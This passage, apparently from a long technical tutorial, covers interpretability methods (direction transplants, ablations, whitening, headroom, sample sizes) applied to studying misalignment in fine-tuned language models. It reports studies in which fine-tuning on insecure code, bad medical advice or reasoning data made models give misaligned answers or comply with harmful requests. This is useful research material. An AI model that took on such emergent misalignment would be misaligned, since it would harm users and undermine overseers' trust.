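| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

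The MLP direction had a large effect on the lead, though transplanting the whole hidden state slightly helped the correct name. Removing the disconnected part also eliminated most of the effect, as in the two-number example. The search even found an effective direction after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so a direction like this can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

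The residual-stream direction held up much better. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream safer because, at a given token position, everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. They also found no part of the stream after layer 8 that was unused by all later components. For the comparison in the last row, they therefore had to approximate the part that mattered with the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read.

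Independent evidence also supported this direction. The earlier heads write to it, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03.

This problem can also occur in the residual stream. A component may read a direction that stays constant across the test prompts and is therefore dormant on them. Information can also travel through other token positions.

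### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a direction that faithfully represents something may also have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the three-number network. The obvious faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out the number that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they transplant along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a faithful direction.

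This example doesn't work, because the remaining vector has a length of about 0.45 and a coordinate transplant requires a unit vector. Rescaling it to length one gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The transplant then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would strengthen their objection.

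The rescaled test has a different weakness. In this network, removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling also gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the misleading direction passes the test too. The test does detect the problem in the two-number example, where removing the disconnected part leaves only b, and transplanting b does nothing.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other measure, the reduction in the correct answer's lead, can be misleading. If the correct answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. This is true, but GPT-2's lead was much larger than in their example. The odds on the correct name averaged about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would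 bring them to roughly 6 to 1. Several components often contribute to an answer, so one direction can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also searched for directions that changed GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. With so little data, the search can find a direction that forces one particular answer and reveals nothing general. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which Geiger joined as a co-author, says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

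The two groups largely agree on the results themselves. In their replication, Wu and colleagues found that the residual-stream direction switched about 70% of answers and the MLP direction about 4%.

### What remains of the objection

Mathematically, a coordinate transplant or an ablation can change the output through a part of the state that was inactive before the intervention. How worrying this is depends on how the researcher found the direction.

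A difference of means avoids the problem in the two-number example. The average states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along a alone, and transplanting along it does nothing. More generally, a dormant direction with the same average coordinate in both groups contributes only sampling noise to their difference. The risk is greater when the search selects directions for their effect on the output, as distributed alignment search does.

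The risk of activating a dormant direction is also greater for additive transplants along directions taken from the model's output weights, like the cautious direction that Galeone and colleagues used to reduce invented answers. Adding such a vector can activate a dormant direction even if the donor and recipient don't differ along it. Success then shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it to do so.

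A useful check is to compare a coordinate transplant with a whole-state transplant at the same place. If only the coordinate transplant has an effect, an inactive pathway is a likely explanation, but the state could also contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found show that later components often oppose a signal, but only partly, so this finding doesn't establish how common near-perfect cancellation is.

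The best evidence would come from tracing the direction in the untouched model. For the medical model, this means finding which layers write to the harmful-advice direction when the model answers a health question, and which later components respond to the normal range of values along that direction.

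## The choice of coordinates

Whether a value along the harmful-advice direction is normal or high depends on the coordinate frame, which involves four choices:

- whose activations define the direction (the parent's or the fine-tuned model's, and on which prompts)
- which value along the direction counts as zero
- the unit of length
- the metric, or rule for judging how similar two directions are

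The frame can change what an ablation does and whether two directions look alike, even though the model stays the same.

### Where zero lies

Suppose the coordinate along a direction d averages 8 on neutral text and 10 when the model gives harmful advice. Ordinary ablation sets it to 0. The two averages differ by only 2, but ablation moves a typical harmful-advice activation by 10, leaving it 8 below the neutral average. If coordinates rarely differ from their average by more than 2, the later layers may never have received a value near 0. Harmful answers might then become rarer because the value is unusual, rather than because the signal for harmful advice is gone. Ablating a random direction is a poor control for this, since activations usually have coordinates near 0 along it already and so change little.

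Setting the coordinate to 8 removes only the difference. The formula for this centred ablation is

h′ = h − (d·(h − μ))d

where μ is a reference activation, here the average on neutral text. With d·μ = 8, an activation with a coordinate of 10 loses 2, and one with a coordinate of 7 gains 1. Every activation ends up at 8, so the ablation also erases the ordinary variation within neutral text.

The result depends on which average we use. If μ is the average over equal amounts of neutral and harmful text, the coordinate ends up at 9, and half the difference remains. Transplants don't have this problem because they use the gap d·h_donor − d·h, and moving the zero point changes both terms by the same amount.

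### Ablating a language

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used centred ablation to study what determines which language small models write in. Srivastav collected activations for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, found the 150 perpendicular directions along which the activations varied most, and picked the one that best separated the languages.

When prompted in Chinese, Qwen 3.5-2B wrote 89.0% of its characters in Chinese. Ablating the direction at layer 24, the last layer, reduced this to 17.6%, while ablating it at early or middle layers had no effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablation at the last layer reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav concludes that the models default to English when they lose the signal for Chinese.

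However, μ was the average over both languages, so the ablation moved the coordinate to roughly the midpoint between them. The models may write English at that midpoint only because the point where they switch languages is closer to the Chinese side.

One of the steering results also counts against an English default. Srivastav added half the average gap between the languages to English prompts at layer 24, and 98.1% of the output was Chinese, although this should bring the average coordinate only to about the midpoint used in the ablation. The interventions differ in that steering keeps adding half the gap after the model has started writing Chinese, while ablation returns every token to the midpoint. The prompts' average coordinates may also differ from those of the United Nations documents that supplied the sentence pairs. It would still be useful to run the ablation on English prompts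 and to try several reference values.

Ablations at the last layer are hard to interpret because steering there often made the models repeat themselves. Srivastav used random directions as controls for steering. At layer 18 of Qwen, with a strength of five gaps, steering with the language direction made 99.4% of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of equal size. In Llama's late layers, random directions sometimes changed the language too, which makes the Llama ablation less convincing.

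Ablation was less complete for Spanish. Srivastav suggests that the models may also encode language along other directions, but the midpoint reference could also be responsible, because it leaves half of the Spanish signal in place. Setting the coordinate to the English average would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The unit of length

Suppose an activation has length 100 and the two conditions differ by 2 along d. Adding 10d changes the activation by only 10% of its length, but that is five times the natural difference between the conditions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each token's own activation length, so tokens with longer activations are changed more, even if they need no more of the behaviour.

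The unit also affects comparisons between training methods. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured the drift along a direction linked to misalignment. A rank-1 LoRA moved the average activation by +15.1 along this direction, and full fine-tuning moved it by −16.1. These shifts are similar in size, but the total drift was 88 for LoRA and 154 for full fine-tuning. Dividing each shift by the total drift gives cosines of +0.17 and −0.10, so LoRA's drift was more concentrated along the direction. The raw numbers are better for measuring how far the activation moved along the direction, and the cosines are better for measuring how large that movement was relative to the total drift.

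Activation length is an especially poor unit for comparing models with different kinds of normalisation. Vardhan and Teja found that rotating an activation harmed Pythia's predictions more than rescaling it, but in TinyLlama small rescalings did about five times as much damage as small rotations. The natural dose is a better unit for these comparisons too.

### Whitening

Cosine similarity can be misleading when all activations share a large average. For example, the activations (9, 2) and (9, −2) have a cosine of 77/85, or about 0.91, but subtracting their average, (9, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which have a cosine of −1. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) therefore measures the cosine between random activations both before and after centring. Differences between activations don't have this problem, because the shared average cancels.

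Even after centring, activations vary much more along some directions than others. **Whitening** rescales the space so that they vary equally along every direction.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. Two datasets give candidate directions along (10, 1) and (10, −1). These look almost identical, with a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The directions match in the first entry and have opposite signs in the second, where a difference of 1 is as unusual as a difference of 10 in the first.

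When entries vary together, the general formula for the whitened cosine is

cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

where Σ is a covariance matrix, as in the Fisher discriminant. Researchers usually add a small constant to the variances first, so that directions with almost no variation don't dominate the result.

Whitening has a large effect on real vectors. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen text embeddings, the vectors that a model produces for words or passages. The average was 0.386 in one model and 0.475 in another. After whitening, it was between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models tested. Whitening normally includes centring, which may account for much of the drop.

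But a whitened cosine doesn't predict the effect of an intervention. If we ablate the direction along (10, 1) from a signal of (10, −1), the remainder is about (0.20, −1.98). Most of the signal's length is gone, but its second entry has almost doubled in size. This follows from the ordinary dot product, whatever the variances are. The whitened cosine of 0 is useful evidence that the two directions differ, but whether the larger second entry matters depends on what the later layers read.

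Whitening can even reverse the sign of a cosine. With the same standard deviations, (10, 3) and (−10, 3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.83 and a whitened cosine of +0.80. The sign matters in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, where Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on reasoning data with no harmful content. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in one model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the other. To explain this, they compared a direction separating refusal from compliance with one separating correct from incorrect solutions. The whitened cosine was negative in most layers, with an average size of about 0.13, and they infer that better reasoning pushes activations away from refusal.

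That inference requires the ordinary cosine, which determines how far a step along one direction moves the coordinate along another. Zhu and colleagues also measured the movement in the layers they linked to decisions about refusal. In the 7B model, fine-tuning moved activations away from refusal in all of these layers, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, it moved them away from refusal in some layers and towards it in others, and the average movement was almost zero. The negative whitened cosine therefore predicted the movement in only one of the two models. The reasoning direction may also partly reflect who wrote the text, because the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own.

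To plan an ablation or a transplant, I would start with the ordinary cosine, then use the whitened one to check whether high-variance directions are responsible for the similarity. Drake and Eberstadt use whitening for a similar check on their misalignment direction. Low variance doesn't make a direction important, and in Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments, the difference of means worked better than directions like Fisher's, which adjust for variance.

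### How large a cosine is

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this formula to treat any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance.

That standard is too easy to meet if the vectors fill only part of the space. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that each layer's outputs in a Llama model cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 that the formula gives. With that spread, a cosine of 0.05 is only 1.5 standard deviations from chance. A better baseline is the spread measured on unrelated directions built the same way as the candidates.

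A clearly non-random cosine may still have no practical importance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* compared directions in Qwen-3.5 9B meant to make the model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer. Directions built from different sets of test questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them didn't change the behaviour.

### The same direction in another context

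What a direction represents can change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe then scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

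The probe might have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples included, which forced it to track the truth in both settings. They tested the new probe by replaying a conversation in which the assistant discusses its own consciousness. Its scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. They also found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

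For our medical model, an average coordinate measured on single questions may therefore be the wrong reference for an ablation twenty messages into a conversation. The reference should come from neutral text in the same kind of context.

In the Gemma experiments, the direction stayed fixed while the activations for the same answers moved across it. Yan (2026) found in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* that the useful direction itself can change. Llama-3-8B added two numbers and wrote the three-digit sum as one token. From layer 17 onwards, transplanting the last token's whole state always transferred the donor's answer, so Yan could focus on that token.

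Yan edited one digit at a time. To change 423 into 453, the edit subtracts a direction for "the tens digit is 2" and adds one for "the tens digit is 5". Both directions are differences of means over sums whose hundreds digit is 4. Edits like this worked, but they mostly failed when the directions came from sums with a different hundreds digit.

The same thing happened with other digits. Yan computed directions for each possible total of the two ones digits and compared them between problems with different tens digits. The average cosine between matching directions was 0.94 at layer 17 but 0.41 at layer 28.

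A rotation explained most of the difference. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the directions for 5 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in context A, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in context B. Changing a 2 into a 5 then requires a step of (1, −1) in A and (1, 1) in B. These steps are perpendicular, so A's step has no component along the one needed in B. A quarter turn converts both of A's directions, and the step between them, into B's.

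To find such a rotation, Yan used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which chooses the matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The rows of A and B are the matching directions in the two contexts, written in a smaller set of coordinates. R is constrained to preserve lengths and angles, so it can rotate or reflect the set of directions but can't distort it. After alignment, the average cosines were between 0.99 and 1.00 at every layer from 17 to 28. The rotated directions also restored most of the edits' success, while random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not.

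The high cosines after alignment are weaker evidence than they look. Any two sets of directions with the same angles among themselves will match perfectly after the right rotation, and directions that each separate one digit from all the others may have similar angles in any context. The editing results are more informative, but Yan fitted each rotation to the target context's own directions, including those it was supposed to supply for the digits in the edit. A stricter test would fit the rotation on eight digits and use it to predict the directions for the other two.

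The experiment shows that a direction can fail to transfer because it is the wrong one for the new context, even when the model still represents the property linearly. If a direction found on questions about chest pain fails on questions about rashes, we should compute a new one from the rash questions before concluding that harmful advice has no direction there.

### From one model to another

The residual stream has no built-in axes, so the same direction can represent unrelated things in two separately trained models, even if their residual streams have the same number of dimensions.

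Zhang and Xin's learned translation between two Pythia models failed, although the models share an architecture and a tokenizer and the translation had an average cosine of 0.97. Even partly replacing the larger model's activations, at a mixing strength of 0.30, reduced the share of replies containing the right answer from 8.8% to 4.9%.

The choice of coordinates helps explain this result. Zhang and Xin trained the translation on activations rescaled to length one, which is why it produced very short vectors. A cosine of 0.97 leaves about 5% of the squared length in error. A direction linked to a behaviour may hold less than that, so a translation could lose the behaviour entirely and still score 0.97. The translation captured 88% of the variation in the rescaled activations, so the high cosine wasn't just due to a shared average. But it was trained to match the activations as a whole, with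 no extra weight on the parts the larger model depends on.

A parent and its fine-tuned copy are easier to compare, because every direction has the same meaning in both until training changes it. Drake and Eberstadt rely on this shared meaning when they transplant a direction between two models that share only their pretraining. Nadaf cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues in which persona directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the fully trained model. This suggests that some directions keep their meaning through far more training than a typical fine-tuning run involves.

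Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that two fine-tuned models use the same direction for similar behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered that rate, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it.

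The two kinds of training may have produced different mechanisms, as the paper argues, but the choice of zero could also explain the result. If the medical model's coordinate along the insecure-code direction averaged −3, setting it to 0 would push the model 3 units towards the kind of misalignment found in the other copy. One could test this by measuring that average and repeating the ablation with the coordinate set to the medical model's own neutral average instead of 0.

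The same measurements are useful before transplanting the harmful-advice coordinate from the fine-tuned model into the parent. If both models have similar coordinates on neutral text, and a direction extracted from the parent also works in the fine-tuned model, there is good reason to treat the fine-tuned model's value as meaningful in the parent. If their neutral averages differ, it is safer to transplant the fine-tuned model's change from its own neutral average than its absolute value.

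## Headroom: whether the behaviour has room to move

A transplant or an ablation can leave a behaviour unchanged because it is already as common or as rare as it can get. A transplant can add at most one percentage point if the recipient already gives harmful answers to 99% of health questions, and an ablation can remove at most one point if the host gives them to only 1%.

Headroom is the distance from a behaviour's baseline rate, measured without the intervention, to the limit the intervention should push it towards. That limit is 100% for a transplant and 0% for an ablation. Suppose the parent model gives harmful answers to 0% of health questions and the medical model to 40%. A transplant into the parent then has 100 percentage points of headroom, an ablation in the medical model has 40, and an ablation in the parent has none.

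In practice, the measured rate of harmful answers often can't reach 0% or 100%. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, even a perfect ablation will leave a measured rate of about 1%. If adding the direction at high strength makes a fifth of the answers incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as harmful, the rate can't exceed 80%.

Headroom depends on the test frame, which is the model, prompts, baseline and measure used to assess an intervention's effect on behaviour. The literature has no settled definition of a "headroom-preserving frame". *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar term, "behavioral headroom", to describe a task on which the model's score has room to change. A workable definition of a headroom-preserving frame is a test frame whose baseline leaves the behaviour room to move in the direction the intervention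 should push it. The parent model on health questions meets this definition for a transplant but not for an ablation.

### One push at three baselines

The same push changes a rate by different amounts depending on where the rate starts. This is easier to see if we convert the rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A model turns scores into probabilities when it picks a token, and adding a fixed amount to one token's score adds exactly that amount to the token's log-odds. For rates of harmful answers, a constant shift in log-odds is only an approximation, because whether an answer is harmful depends on many tokens.

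Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718. A rate of 1% has odds of 1/99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 2.718 gives odds of 0.0275, which correspond to a rate of 2.7%.

| Baseline | Log-odds raised by 1 | Log-odds lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% |

A transplant that shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount in three models can add 23.1 percentage points at a baseline of 50%, but only 1.7 at 1% and 0.6 at 99%. Someone who compared only the percentage-point gains might wrongly conclude that the direction matters a lot in the first model and hardly at all in the others.

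The 1% row also shows that headroom alone isn't enough. A transplant there has 99 points of room, but a moderate push raises the rate very little. Quirke's comparison prompts were a more extreme case. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the function vector left the success rate at zero.

An average rate of 50% can be misleading too. If half the questions get a harmful answer 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, the average is 50%, but raising every question's log-odds by 1 lifts it only to 51.2%, because each question is already near 0% or 100%. The baseline for each question is therefore worth checking as well as the average.

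### What a low baseline costs in responses

A behaviour near the floor also takes far more data to study. The usual approximation for the number of responses needed in each arm (with and without the intervention) is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to two conventional choices. One is a significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the intervention does nothing. The other is a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

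To detect an ablation that halves a rate of 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 responses per arm. Detecting a halving from 1% takes about 4,700. For rare behaviours, the number needed is roughly 47 divided by the baseline rate as a proportion. Detecting a halving of the medical model's 40% would take only about 80. Detecting the upward push in the table takes about 66 responses per arm from a baseline of 50%, 1,000 from 1% and 2,700 from 99%.

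These figures assume the responses are independent. A hundred answers to each of eight questions make 800 responses, but if the ablation works on some questions but not others, the effective sample size is eight. Aamir and Bin Adil allowed for this in their capitulation study by resampling whole questions, with all their conversations, to calculate their intervals.

They also chose questions that left room for the behaviour. A model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave, so they asked each model all 568 questions once and dropped the ones it got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B passed 381, and a stricter grading later counted 345 as correct at the start of the main run. It flipped in 18.3% of conversations that began with a correct answer. Including the other questions would have lowered the rate to about 11%, because the model had no correct answer to abandon on most of them.

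A null result can be informative if the behaviour has enough room to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate without ablation was 21.2%, and the interval for the change excluded a fall of more than 2 percentage points, so the ablation probably removed less than a tenth of the flips. If the baseline had been 1%, an interval reaching down to −2 points would have been compatible with the behaviour disappearing completely.

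A positive control can show that a behaviour can move in a given frame. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that process video, found no sign that they used the spatial information it tested. A different change to the input did alter the same model's answers, which makes the spatial null result more informative. For the medical model, the control could be a system prompt that urges caution. If the prompt lowers the rate of harmful answers and the ablation doesn't, the rate wasn't already too low to fall. The control should be fairly gentle, because a very strong intervention can move a behaviour that a moderate one doesn't.

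### Floor and ceiling in GPT-2

Huang tested GPT-2 small on two tasks, one where its accuracy was near the ceiling and one where it was at the floor, with 200 examples of each. In the copying task, the model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums.

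Huang then removed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn. Accuracy on the sums couldn't fall any further. Accuracy on copying could fall, but only if the damage was severe enough to make some other word the model's first choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. This averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, equivalent to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. (A probability of 44% is compatible with near-perfect accuracy, because the right word only has to beat each of the others.)

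To avoid picking heads that looked important by luck, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on half of the copying examples, then measured the effect of removing them on the other half. On average, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of five heads that Huang drew for either control reached 0.412.

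A drop from 44% to 29% needn't change the model's first choice, so accuracy might have missed much of this effect. The choice of measure matters even more for the claim that the five heads are specific to copying. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right sum, by 0.273 on average. Accuracy would have shown no damage to arithmetic no matter what the heads did, so any fall in copying accuracy would have looked specific to copying.

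The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by only 0.139 in log-probability, and random sets of heads matched that gap about 8% of the time. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 and random sets matched it 27% of the time. The evidence for specificity in GPT-2 is therefore weak. It is much stronger in the smaller DistilGPT2, where the gap was 0.492 and no random set matched it. DistilGPT2 also failed every sum, but it scored 90.0% on copying, so it was further from the ceiling than GPT-2.

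Huang also found a problem that more headroom would not fix. The original software overwrote part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together, so it removed a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The effects it measured correlated with the correct ones at 0.057, and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five.

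The experiment removed heads, not directions, and both models are small and closely related. Setting a head's output to zero may also have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to what the head normally does. These limits don't affect the lesson about accuracy, because a score of zero can't fall, whichever part of the model we remove.

### Graded measures

Switching to a graded measure such as log-probability is often the easiest way to gain headroom, because the model and prompts can stay the same. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured steering by the change in logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. This gives a number for every prompt, which made it possible to count how often steering pushed the model the wrong way, something an average would hide.

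These measures need a fixed answer to score, but harmful medical advice can take many forms. One could write a harmful and a sound reply to each question and compare their log-probabilities, but the model might never write either reply by itself. One could also average the judge's ratings instead of counting answers below a cutoff. With Nadaf's cutoff of 30 out of 100, a transplant that lowered every rating from 90 to 40 would leave the misalignment rate at zero, but the average rating would fall by 50 points.

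A graded effect may, however, have little to do with behaviour. Removing Huang's five heads made the right sums less likely, but GPT-2 wasn't going to give them anyway. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 also reduced the correct name's lead far more than it changed the answers. For this reason, Quirke recorded how often the top-ranked answer changed as well as the changes in log-probability. If ablating the harmful-advice direction made harmful replies slightly less probable but the medical model still gave them 40% of the time, we could say that the direction influences the model's preferences on these questions, but not that the harmful answers depend on it.

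### Dividing by the available room

Some researchers divide an effect by the largest effect that was possible. For a transplant that raises a rate from p to p′, the normalised effect is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

and for an ablation that lowers it from p to p′, it is

(p − p′) / p

Normalising by the available room is meant to make results from different baselines comparable, but it doesn't do that very well. A transplant that adds 1 to the log-odds closes 46% of the available room at a baseline of 50%, 1.7% at 1%, and 63% at 99%. Of the three, the effect at 99% is the smallest in raw percentage points but the largest after normalisation, even though the change in log-odds is the same. The change in log-odds is a better measure for comparing the strength of transplants, provided neither the baseline nor the new rate is exactly 0% or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

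The normalised effect also becomes unstable when there is little room to move. If the host gives 2 harmful answers out of 100 without the ablation and 1 with it, that difference of a single answer is a normalised effect of 50%.

Many studies report an effect as a fraction of the gap between two conditions. A transplant's effect might be divided by the difference between donor and recipient, and recovery in a restoration test is divided by the original damage. Error in measuring the gap therefore adds error to the fraction. Suppose the recipient gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the donor 14%, and the recipient after the transplant 13%. The transplant seems to close 75% of the gap. But with 400 responses from each model, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the true gap is 8 points, the same 3-point rise closes 38% of it, and if it is 2 points, 150%. The true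 gap could also be zero, which would make the fraction meaningless.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) fits models to the choices of simulated participants and measures how the models' predictions change when one participant's reward history is swapped for another's. The policy that generated the choices gives the correct change. The paper doesn't report each model's change as a percentage of the correct one, because the correct change can be very small. Normalised effects are most useful when the denominator is large and well measured, and even then a study should report the original rates beside them.

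### Another prompt

A different prompt can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each from three separately trained copies. They ran the test both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

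| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Detecting an ablation that halves the behaviour's rate would take nearly 12,000 responses per arm if the starting rate were 0.4%, but about 150 if it were 25.0%. The researchers didn't run any ablations, and they had no access to the activations of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they trained both models through OpenAI's interface. They also reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model in which one could try the experiment.

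The cue can be much subtler than a request for code. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and those for fish dishes contained poison. After training with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

Context can move a behaviour's rate from near 0% to near 100%. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data, under a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. When asked their name, the models almost never said Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. A vaguely similar prompt, which told the model to be funny when roleplaying, produced rates from 0% in some copies to 90%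 in others. The average over those copies would suggest plenty of headroom for both tests, but an ablation could not lower the rate in copies at 0%, and a transplant could raise it only slightly in copies at 90%.

A changed prompt needs its own control, because it might make any model misbehave. An instruction to give dangerous medical advice would produce plenty of misbehaviour for an ablation to reduce in most models, but the models would just be obeying the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues gave the coding system prompt to GPT-4o without fine-tuning and saw no misaligned answers. They ran a similar check on GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. A prompt with the same educational framing raised that model's misalignment from near zero to 7.1%, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the prompt. So these prompts brought out something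 the models had learned in training.

Suppose an ablation cuts misalignment from 25% to 5% under the new coding system prompt. Even with good controls, we still wouldn't know whether the rare misaligned answers without that prompt depend on the same direction. The direction could also represent the prompt's cue that the answer should look like code. In that case, ablating it may reduce misalignment by stopping the model from detecting that the context resembles its training data. A simple check is whether the ablated model still writes its answers as Python strings. If it does, it can still process the instruction, and the direction is more likely to be involved in the misalignment itself.

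The earlier ablation had no visible effect at 0.4%, and that result is still not evidence about the ordinary prompts, whatever happens under the coding prompt.

### Another recipient or host

We can also choose a model that rarely shows the behaviour for the transplant and one that often shows it for the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt did this by transplanting the direction into a model that could express it coherently and ablating it in one that misbehaved often enough to improve.

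The parent and its fine-tuned copy are a natural pair for these tests. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used such a pair to study how a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. The researchers computed a direction from the student's activations on 1,024 number prompts. Adding it to the reference model made the trait significantly more common, and replacing the student's coordinate along it with the reference model's value removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Both tests had room to succeed because the reference model lacked the trait and the student had it. The reference model's value was also a more natural replacement than zero.

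Earlier checkpoints from the donor's training run can also serve as recipients. *Copying Before Suppression* examined a stage of training at which a model did worse than chance because it scored the wrong answer above the right one. Transplanting the weights of one attention head from a later checkpoint into checkpoints from this stage reversed the ranking in all of them. The recipients started well below zero on a graded measure, so they had ample room to rise.

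If a direction produces harmful advice in model A and removing it reduces harmful advice in model B, it is sufficient for the behaviour in A and necessary for some of it in B. To conclude that the direction is both sufficient and necessary in either model, we have to assume that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. But A might respond to the direction through layers that B doesn't use for this, and B might depend on other signals that A lacks. The assumption is fairly safe for a parent model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, but much less safe for two models trained on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* showed this with two Olmo models, where ablating one model's misalignment direction made the other more misaligned.

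A baseline rate near the middle avoids the extra premise, because both tests can then run in one model on the same prompts. With Jalal-Kamali's requests, Llama asked a clarifying question 42 times out of 100, so steering could move the rate a long way in either direction. For a medical model trained with LoRA, one could try reducing the adapter's scale until the model gives harmful answers about half the time. This wouldn't help if the model went straight from always giving a harmful answer to never giving one on each individual question, so one would need to check the rate for each question separately.

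### Choosing the frame before the results

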